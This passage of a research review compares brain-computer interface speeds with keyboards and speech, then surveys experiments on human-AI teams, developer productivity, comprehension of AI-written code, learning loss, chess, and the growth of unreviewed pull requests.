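The speech system's headline speed and accuracy come from different conditions. In tests with set sentences, it got more than 99% of words right when the man tried to speak aloud, at 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, it reached 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. In daily life he preferred the silent method, and the decoder got 53% of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If 96.5% of words were correct and errors fell at random, about 68% of such sentences would be perfect, so conversation is evidently harder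 to decode than the test sentences. Some of the gap may reflect tiredness, long sentences, and the older decoder he used for most of the trial.

Speech decoding has become far more reliable since 2023, but no faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports two earlier results: 78 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary, and 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The system with the larger vocabulary had an error rate of 23.8%, which The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices* compares with the 99.2% accuracy achieved in 2026. Before speech decoding, the record belonged to a man who imagined writing by hand. *Decoding Handwriting Trajectories from Intracortical Brain Signals for Brain‐to‐Text Communication* reports that he produced about 90 characters a minute, with 94.1% of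 them correct before any language software corrected the text.

Counting words per minute also leaves out part of what the patients regain. In a June 2025 study, the man with ALS used a related system that turned his brain activity directly into a voice, with tone, emphasis and even song. A listener can tell from tone whether "You're going" is a statement, a question or an order, but not from the written words alone.

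### Comparison with a keyboard, a mouse and a voice

The same man had typed about 6.3 words a minute with a device he controlled by moving his head, and the implant made him nearly nine times as fast. That is faster than an average person types on a smartphone (about 36 words a minute), but less than half the speed of a very good typist and about a third of the speed of conversation (roughly 160 words a minute). The finger-movement system is slower than smartphone typing, though its best user matched the accuracy of able-bodied typing.

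Brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery do much worse at pointing. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for a commercial headband. Because the tests differ, ranking the headband precisely against implants is risky, but given the tenfold gap, a healthy person would almost certainly do better with the mouse.

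All the implant results come from people who had lost the use of their hands, their voice or both. They show that an implant can restore communication, but not that a healthy person would do better with one than with a keyboard, a mouse or a microphone. A healthy person with the speech implant would presumably talk instead and have ordinary dictation software transcribe 160 words a minute.

### Reading thoughts as well as movements

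These systems decode attempted movements of the hand, tongue or lips. Researchers can train a decoder by asking a patient to try to say "pah" a hundred times, because they know what each signal should mean. They cannot collect a hundred clean examples of her doubting a business plan, because she may not know when the doubt began, and thinking about the plan in the meantime will make the hundredth doubt different from the first. When decoding brain regions involved in planning and judgement, researchers also have no muscle movement to check the decoder against.

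Even a decoder that could read such states would have to separate those the person wanted to share from the rest. Jiang points out that the brain prepares words it never uses and actions it then cancels. A speech decoder has to distinguish the sentence someone means to say from one she is reading, imagining or trying to suppress. Suppose a woman is writing an email to a colleague who has missed a deadline. Within a few seconds she may think of three insults, an excuse on his behalf and the polite sentence she eventually sends. A device that transmitted all five would have a higher throughput than her keyboard, but she wouldn't want to use it because it would send the four she had decided to leave out.

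She therefore has to select and confirm what goes out, which limits her speed no matter how many electrodes are added. If she reads 300 words a minute and checks every word, she can approve at most 300 a minute, even if the decoder produces thousands. That would still be nearly twice the speed of conversation. To go faster, she would have to approve sentences unread or let the software act on its prediction of what she wants. Prediction can save effort, as it already does on phones, but it raises the same problem as with the hospital buyer, who no longer knows whether the orders are hers.

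Jiang expects better interfaces to bring large benefits at first, by bypassing damaged nerves, correcting errors and saving effort. The benefits should then level off, because further gains depend on how quickly a person can think of something worth sending.

### Writing into the brain

Devices that send information into the nervous system work best when engineers know how the nerves encode that information. A cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve, enables many deaf people to follow speech with only about two dozen electrodes. This is possible because each place along the inner ear corresponds to a pitch, so engineers know which electrodes should signal a high note. Jiang reports that electrical stimulation of the brain has produced sensations of touch that helped a user control a robotic arm. Other implants detect the start of an epileptic seizure or the abnormal rhythms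 of Parkinson's disease and respond with pulses that interrupt the harmful pattern but convey no information to the patient.

Vision has proved harder. Zheng and Meister judged retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" in 2024, because after decades of work every patient who had one was still legally blind. That verdict now looks too sweeping, since a 2025 trial of a newer implant called PRIMA reported that most patients who completed a year could read more letters on an eye chart. Zheng and Meister's alternative, a camera and a computer that describe the scene aloud, is still attractive for many blind people. A person crossing a road mainly needs to know that a bus is coming, and a spoken warning can convey that without the rest of the scene.

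Nobody knows how to write a fact into a brain, because a brain has no known file format. A computer can open a document because the program that saved it and the program that reads it follow the same rules. To load the fact that a museum is on 53rd Street, a device would have to change the connections that link a person's idea of the museum to her idea of the street, and leave the rest of her memories intact. Researchers cannot yet locate those connections, and would find different ones in the next person. Storage space is not the obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, while someone who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night for a century, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

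Jiang sets aside loading factual knowledge and concentrates on skills, where the difficulty is easier to see. If a device copied a pattern of activity from a concert pianist's brain into a beginner's, the pattern would be tuned to the pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, not the beginner's. The beginner would still have to practise until her own brain and body worked together, though stimulation might help her learn faster by giving better feedback or making her brain more ready to change. Learning mathematics four times as fast would help adults keep pace more than many faster keyboards would, but no implant has come close to demonstrating such an improvement.

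### What an implant could add to a screen

Bostrom doubted that implants would move information much better than the eyes and hands already do, and the measurements so far support him. A reader takes in 28 to 45 bits per second from a screen, which costs much less than brain surgery. Zheng and Meister similarly predict that even with the high-bandwidth link to AI that Musk wants, his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could handle.

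Advocates can reply that latency, the delay between a signal and the response to it, matters as well as throughput, and so does effort. An implant might detect that a driver is about to brake before her foot moves. At 120 kilometres an hour, saving a fifth of a second would stop the car nearly seven metres sooner. But the implant can save only the time between her decision and her movement, whereas a car that brakes by itself can react before she has noticed the danger. This argument is strongest for tasks, such as steering a robotic arm, that repeatedly need fast human judgement a machine cannot yet supply.

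Reduced effort is the stronger argument for implants, at least in principle. The man with ALS chose silent speech because it tired him less, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In practice, today's implants still take a lot of work. His care partners needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment, and he had to recalibrate the cursor each day. He could press the buttons in the system's own menus with the brain-controlled cursor, but he usually used an eye tracker, which a healthy person can buy and use without surgery.

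Some of this inconvenience will disappear. Paradromics has begun a trial of an implant with more than 400 electrodes. The first participant is a 68-year-old woman with a rare disease of the nerves that control movement. A thin wire under her skin connects the implant to a wireless transmitter in her chest, so nothing has to pass through the skin. If such devices eventually worked all day with no preparation, people could compare them fairly with a phone. For a healthy person, the implant would still have to offer enough extra convenience to justify surgery.

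### The risks of surgery

Doctors do not yet know how large those risks are over many years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews devices that penetrate the brain, lie on its surface or sit inside its blood vessels. Published trials report neurological and wound complications, side effects of stimulation, and changes in the devices and their materials. Some participants also lost functions they may have come to depend on. The numbers are hard to compare because trials are small, sometimes include the same people, and count exposure differently. Few researchers have been able to examine devices after removal. Tu proposes collecting the same data on every patient, from before the operation until the device is no longer used, and does not regard any type of implant as generally safe.

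Whether the operation is worth the risk depends partly on how fast a person can already communicate. Someone who can communicate at 6 words a minute may gladly accept a risk of infection or bleeding to reach 56. Someone who already types at 80 would take the same risk and might end up slower.

In 2014, Philip Kennedy, an American neurologist who had developed implants for paralysed patients, had a surgeon in Belize put electrodes into the speech area of his own brain, although he was healthy. He wanted recordings from someone who could report exactly what he was saying or imagining. After the operation he temporarily lost the ability to speak. He recovered and recorded his brain activity for several weeks, until doctors had to remove the electronics because the wound would not close properly. The experiment produced data for research on decoding speech, but it did not let him think or communicate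 any faster. It shows that at least one person without a disability would choose an implant before anyone could promise him a benefit.

### Devices that avoid surgery

Healthy people are more likely to accept a device that stays outside the skull, but the skull weakens and blurs the brain's electrical signals. Magnetic signals pass through it more cleanly. Dolan's *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* describes Brain2Qwerty, a system from Meta that tries to exploit this. Thirty-five healthy, skilled typists memorised sentences and typed them, some with electrodes on the scalp and some in a helmet-like scanner that measured the magnetic fields around their heads. With the magnetic scanner, the software got 29% of characters wrong on average and 18% wrong for the best participant. This is impressive for a device that never touches the brain, and it might one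 day help patients who cannot have surgery. But the volunteers were typing at the time, so the keyboard already provided a much more accurate record of each sentence.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid the trade-off between surgery and signal quality. It raised $252 million in its first large funding round, and OpenAI describes its goal as safe interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" that combine biology, devices and AI. The company plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and to carry signals through the tissue with ultrasound. Its founders include Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, all experienced researchers in the field. Ultrasound can cover large areas of the brain, but existing methods mostly detect changes in blood flow, which trail the activity of neurons by a second or more. That delay would be acceptable for recognising someone's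 mood but too long for steering a cursor. Merge's molecules are meant to overcome such limits, but the company has not yet published results in people, and investors' support is not evidence that the method works.

Passive BCIs, the mental-state sensors that Zander works on, need much less information from the signal. Suppose a headset estimates every ten seconds whether a student is confused, and is right 80% of the time. If she is confused half the time, each estimate carries about 0.28 bits, or about 0.03 bits per second, hundreds of times less than typing. She could convey far more by pressing a key whenever she was confused, but students rarely do that, and a tutoring program that slowed down at the right moments might help her understand more without any effort from her. The headset would also be wrong about 72 times an hour, so the program would have to wait for several estimates to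 agree before responding.

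## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

A person and an AI can exchange enough information through an ordinary screen to work as a team, and researchers have tested many such teams. They ask whether the pair does better work than either could alone, and whether the person comes to understand more. These outcomes can differ, since someone who copies every answer from an excellent AI will hand in excellent work without learning anything from it.

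To judge how well a person works with an AI, researchers need three scores: the person's alone, the AI's alone and the pair's. If the pair outscores the person, the AI has augmented her. If the pair outscores both the person and the AI, it has achieved synergy. Many experiments leave out the AI's score, so they can show that the AI helps the person but not that the pair does better than the AI alone.

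Experiments also use different scales, so researchers often express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 standard deviations is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Pairs against their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI. The AI usually helped the person, but on the measures the researchers chose, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever scored higher.

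| Type of experiment | Pair compared with its better member, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

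The gain on creative tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that on these tasks people supplied ideas while the AI filled in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made the final one. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their pairs gained 0.22 standard deviations on average, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

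The contrast between the last two rows matters most for anyone hoping to keep pace. When the AI was better than the person at the task, removing the person would have improved the results. A profession can move from the fourth row to the fifth because the AI improves, even if its members remain as good at their jobs as before. Expertise offered no obvious protection, since the participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the type of participant made no significant difference.

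Results varied widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, and working together might help most on those. Any preference among journals for positive results is unlikely to explain the losses, since it would have made pairs look better than they were.

### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

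Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the answers and changes 15 of them. She corrects five of the AI's ten errors but also changes ten right answers to wrong ones. The pair scores 90 + 5 − 10 = 85, which is worse than the AI alone.

With yes-or-no questions, a reviewer raises the score only if more than half of her overrides correct errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a random override corrects an error one time in ten, so she has to beat chance by a factor of more than five. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she has to beat it by a factor of more than 50.

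The table follows the same reviewer as the AI improves. She always catches half of its errors and wrongly overrules one in nine of its correct answers.

| AI alone, out of 100 | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 7.8 | 77.2 |
| 80 | 10 | 8.9 | 81.1 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 86.9 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 11 | 88.5 |

A manager who tracked only the pair's score would see it rise steadily and might credit the reviewer, even though the pair has scored lower than the AI would alone since the AI passed about 82. The reviewer could adapt by overruling the AI less often. To match the best AI in the table while still catching half of its errors, she could wrongly overrule no more than about one in 200 of its correct answers.

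Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time. People improved on the AI's answers when classifying pictures of birds but made them worse when spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per hundred pictures. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which means they spoiled four more of its answers per hundred than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

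The break-even point changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a mechanic overrules an AI that has passed a car's brakes. If missing a fault is 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary repair, she does more good than harm as long as she is right more than once in 21 overrides. If all mistakes are equally bad but there are more than two possible answers, the AI must be wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

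A person can also contribute without deciding when to overrule the AI. If she and the AI judge each case independently, a formula can combine their answers according to how reliable each has been. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes synergy from such combinations as well documented. Her role is useful as long as she catches things the AI misses, but she has little control because the formula determines how much her opinion counts.

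### Learning when to overrule the AI

Most participants in the pooled experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers that reported the experiments. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never told them which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

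Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs that had both explanations and feedback beat their better member working alone by 0.30 standard deviations, while pairs that had only explanations did 0.31 worse. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference overall. A person who reads a plausible explanation but never learns whether the answer was right may become more confident in it.

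The evidence for this is weak. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and the average gain could plausibly be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so some other feature of those experiments may have produced the difference. The finding is worth testing in better trials, but it isn't enough reason to expect synergy.

Learning can also improve a pair's performance by reducing the person's role. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to follow the better-performing AI when they received informative signals. If a reviewer learned to follow the AI every time, the pair would no longer do worse than the AI alone, but she would contribute nothing to the decisions.

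Many jobs give poor feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the people she turned down would have repaid. She may therefore work with an AI for a decade and still not know which of its recommendations to distrust.

### Trials with newer tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment on whether AI sped up experienced programmers in their own work. METR recruited 16 developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

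The setting favoured the developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so the developers knew a great deal that the AI did not. The AI slowed them down, which is the reverse of the objection that people slow machines down. But the trial is small, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

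METR's follow-up involved 57 developers, over 800 tasks and more recent tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

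These figures probably understate the benefit, because developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, though this may also be because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The first trial may have had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR calls its new data very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown.

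People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Some of the reported gain is probably real, because the tools have improved a great deal. But people who feel that AI is helping them keep up may be wrong, as were the 16 experienced developers who felt faster with AI when they were actually slower.

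Other trials have found clearer gains. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) cites three field experiments in which 4,867 developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with larger gains among the less experienced. None of the software trials described here tested an AI alone on the same tasks, so they measure how much AI helps developers but not how much the developers add to what the AI could do alone.

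Results in one field may not carry over to another. In a laboratory biology trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference on the main outcome between people with and without AI help. A trial of that size could miss a moderate benefit, so the result is evidence only against a large one. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, and a chatbot can describe a technique but can't carry it out.

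### Knowing one's own work

Programmers usually understand code they have written by hand. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether this remains true when an AI helps. They asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. For a third task, participants only read the description. In an unannounced test, participants were then asked to find errors that the researchers had planted in both programs and in an unfamiliar solution to the third task.

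| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error found | Found from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 59% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 60 seconds | 34% |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 109 seconds | Not applicable |

Participants therefore understood the AI-assisted code less well than their own but better than a stranger's. The gap between hand-written and AI-assisted code is modest and only just statistically significant. It might be wider with a stronger model, because Oertel and colleagues used a small one that always failed one of the tasks at the first attempt. Participants therefore had to work on its code, and five of them said that making mistakes had helped them later.

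The AI also cut the average time to write a program from about 25 minutes to under 15, while searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer. Suppose someone wrote such programs for eight hours, and each later turned out to contain four errors. By hand, she would write about 19 programs and could find 67 of their 76 errors. With AI, she would write 33 and could find 106 of 132. She would understand more code in total, but she would miss 26 errors instead of 9. Whether that counts as keeping pace depends on whether she wants to understand as much code as possible or to answer for all the code she releases.

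Larger tasks may widen the gap. Alimena describes a similar experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, in which 69 students, researchers and professionals worked with and without AI. The median participant completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, but answered 87.5% of technical questions about the code correctly, compared with 100% without AI. Oertel and colleagues review two smaller studies, with 15 and 21 participants, that found no clear change in comprehension.

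The largest loss appeared when an AI agent edited the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used an agent, while the other wrote the code themselves with help from a chatbot that gave only general advice and short snippets. The agent group built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Novices using an agent produced work as accurate as that of experts using one, so it was no longer possible to tell from the finished page who understood the code.

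Some of the questions tested knowledge that a person who directs agents may not need, such as which elements appeared in the code. The agent's users also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for, which matters more. They did not do clearly worse when asked how a change to the code would affect the page. When they later had to extend their games without the agent, they did slightly better than the other students, but only because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the agent's users did worse.

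AI help with reading code may not reduce mental effort either, although Buterin hoped that closer links with computers would. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an AI assistant did not improve participants' answers to questions about code. It raised their measured mental workload, but they did not report that the task felt harder. The added workload may come from having to follow both the code and the assistant's explanation of it.

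### Learning something new

Keeping pace also means learning things that did not exist last year. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. A random half could use a chatbot that could write the full solution, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise AI-written code.

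The developers were told to work as fast as they could, and they did not study the library for its own sake. When people set out to learn, AI can help. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found that people who had used AI during a learning session did better on a test taken without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the study had 211 participants and found a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. Learning without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so AI added about a quarter to that benefit.

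Participants with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. A smaller advantage remained a week later, which is better evidence that they had learned something. Still, a week is short, and the result needs replication.

Other trials found no clear gain or loss in learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Fan and colleagues, with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with some able to ask an AI for help, then alone again. Their scores rose by 1.95 points if they had no AI, by 1.66 if help was expensive and by 1.32 if it was cheap. This pattern fits with people asking for more help when it was cheaper, but the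 difference between no AI and cheap AI could well be chance.

People often face deadlines and want to learn on the same day. An employee who has to deliver a report by five o'clock is more like the developers with the new library. If she works under deadlines most of the time, the AI may help her finish her work while leaving her less able to judge it.

### After the AI is taken away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. Participants solved problems with or without a GPT-5-based chatbot that already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

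| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped (after losing AI / never had it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment by Liu and colleagues exaggerated the effect because its screening removed more weak participants from the group without AI. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers screened everyone with a test before the AI became available, the difference between the groups shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

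The remaining effect is worth taking seriously because it appeared in two kinds of task. It is less clear that people lost any skill, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to subtract fractions. The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers. Participants also earned the same whatever they answered, so those used to instant help had little reason to keep trying. For a worker who must take over when a system fails, reluctance to try could do as much damage as lost skill, but it might disappear more quickly. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted.

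Studies of longer AI use can better detect the loss of practised skill, but their results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that reported signs of deskilling in doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The study followed ordinary practice in several hospitals rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes could explain the result. An experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they wrote without it in a later session. Only 18 participants returned for that session, so the finding needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

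### Designs that preserve learning

In several of these studies, people who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who asked it to do the work. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the chatbot from recordings of their participants. In three, people asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the AI to write or fix the code, and their averages ranged from 24% to 39%. The best scorers had the AI write code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. They took about 24 minutes, while people who delegated everything took 19.5.

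Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Participants who used the chatbot mainly for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had no access to AI, while those who asked for answers solved 65%. Participants who had access to the chatbot but never used it solved 89%. Neither they nor the people without access had help, so the non-users must have been more able or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for hints may have differed from the others in the same way, so their results don't establish that hints are harmless.

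Trials that assign the design at random avoid this problem. Bastani and colleagues (2025), whom Liu and colleagues cite, gave high school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Using it harmed the students' later work without AI, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Alimena describes a seven-week trial by Nathaniel and colleagues in which 124 students learned more programming logic with structured use of AI than with unguided use. This trial shows that structure helps people who use AI, but not that they learn more than they would without AI.

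A teacher can provide simple structure by having students predict what a program will do before they consult the AI, or by planting errors for them to diagnose. Telling people what they will need to remember may also help. In experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues review, people who stored information outside their heads did better at the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. When they knew about the test in advance, almost all of the harm disappeared.

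Users may not choose such designs. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment said they understood less with the agent but preferred it because it was quick and easy. Schools and employers can insist on slower designs if they are willing to accept the extra time.

### From short sessions to daily use

Most of these trials lasted less than two hours, so even seven weeks is long for one. Over years, people might learn which of an AI's answers to distrust, or they might lose the knowledge needed to judge them. Oertel and colleagues cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual GPS use to poorer spatial memory, but navigating is a narrower skill than understanding public affairs or supervising software.

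The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled also predate most of today's language models, and the later trials used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and other models that are no longer among the best. Better models should outperform the person more often, and pairs lost most when the AI was the stronger of the two. Better models may also give better explanations, which could help people who take the time to ask for them. We can't tell from the old results which effect will be larger.

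The trials also do not test strong coupling. Participants typed questions into a box and could ignore the replies. The AI did not learn their habits over months, read their mental state or act before they asked. A researcher who directs 16 agents is also doing a different job from a student who checks one answer at a time. She may contribute most by choosing what the agents work on, but an experiment in which everyone gets the same task cannot measure that contribution.

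A better test would follow people for a year or more in work where new problems keep arising. It would compare AI alone, people alone and people with AI, and participants would regularly have to explain their results and find planted errors. Volunteers for the group without AI may be hard to find, because some of METR's developers were unwilling to spend half their working time without it.

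## What happened where people and machines already work as one system

Chess players have worked with computers since the 1990s, and software companies record every change to their code. The records from both fields lack the control groups of a good experiment, but they cover years instead of hours, so they can show how a person's contribution changes as the machine she works with improves.

### Chess

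In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov where both players could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. With a machine to check every move, neither player made the small tactical errors that Kasparov was so good at exploiting.

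In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with powerful computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. They were skilled at managing the programs, including knowing which positions to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat strong players with a worse one.

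People who hoped that hybrids would stay ahead of machines often used chess as their favourite example. An opinion piece in Discover from the early 2010s cited Advanced Chess as proof that a person with a computer is far better than either alone. The author thought computers were better at tactics and people at strategy, and compared them to the two halves of a brain. He expected people to keep abstraction and imagination while devices took over memory and calculation, until nobody could tell where the person ended and the computer began. He also thought it pointless to build machines to do what people naturally do well.

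Since 2017, chess programs that learn by playing against themselves have produced strategic ideas that grandmasters study and copy. A grandmaster who overrules a leading program today usually chooses a worse move. The period Licklider called the "interim", when people and computers together do better than either alone, lasted less than twenty years in over-the-board chess.

Correspondence chess gives the person a better chance to contribute, because players have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use programs. A skilled player can choose openings that keep the position complicated and decide which lines the program should analyze overnight. These choices now seldom change the result, since nearly all games between the best correspondence players end in draws.

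The draws make it hard to tell how much the players still contribute. If neither side makes a mistake, a game of chess is almost certainly a draw, so once a program can avoid mistakes on its own, no partner can improve its score. Research, business and politics have no such limit, so people might keep contributing there for longer. But chess also gives quick and clear feedback, which should have made it unusually easy to learn when to overrule the machine.

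### Twice as much code to check

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of changes that a colleague can inspect before it is added to the main code. This review catches errors and teaches developers what their colleagues have built.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for as much AI as anyone wanted. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

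AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI raised their output by about 46% at the level of use they had reached by the end. Output rose by about 12% when developers first used AI and grew further as they used it more. But developers chose when and how much to use it, and busy people may simply have used it more. Estimates from two other statistical methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain could be due to chance.

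The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| What people did with each pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
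| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person had looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Automated reviewers made up much of the difference, examining about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19% at first.

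This comes close to testing what happens when an organisation removes the person. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not seem to need an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. The lost comments may have prevented few serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. But some faults take longer than two weeks to surface, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and any code that has become hard to maintain. Counting reversals also does not measure how much less the developers knew about each other's work.

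Reviewers of open-source software, which anyone may read and copy, also have much more to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code the typical regular contributor produced rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on pull requests (proposed code changes) with traces of AI, and to 46% on the others. Many of the others probably contained AI-written code too, because most of it leaves no trace.

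These figures describe somewhat different groups of pull requests, but multiplying them suggests that the total number of comments stayed level or rose by up to 30%. Reviewers seem to give about as much attention as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Some of that code may need less attention if an AI writes longer but simpler code than a person would.

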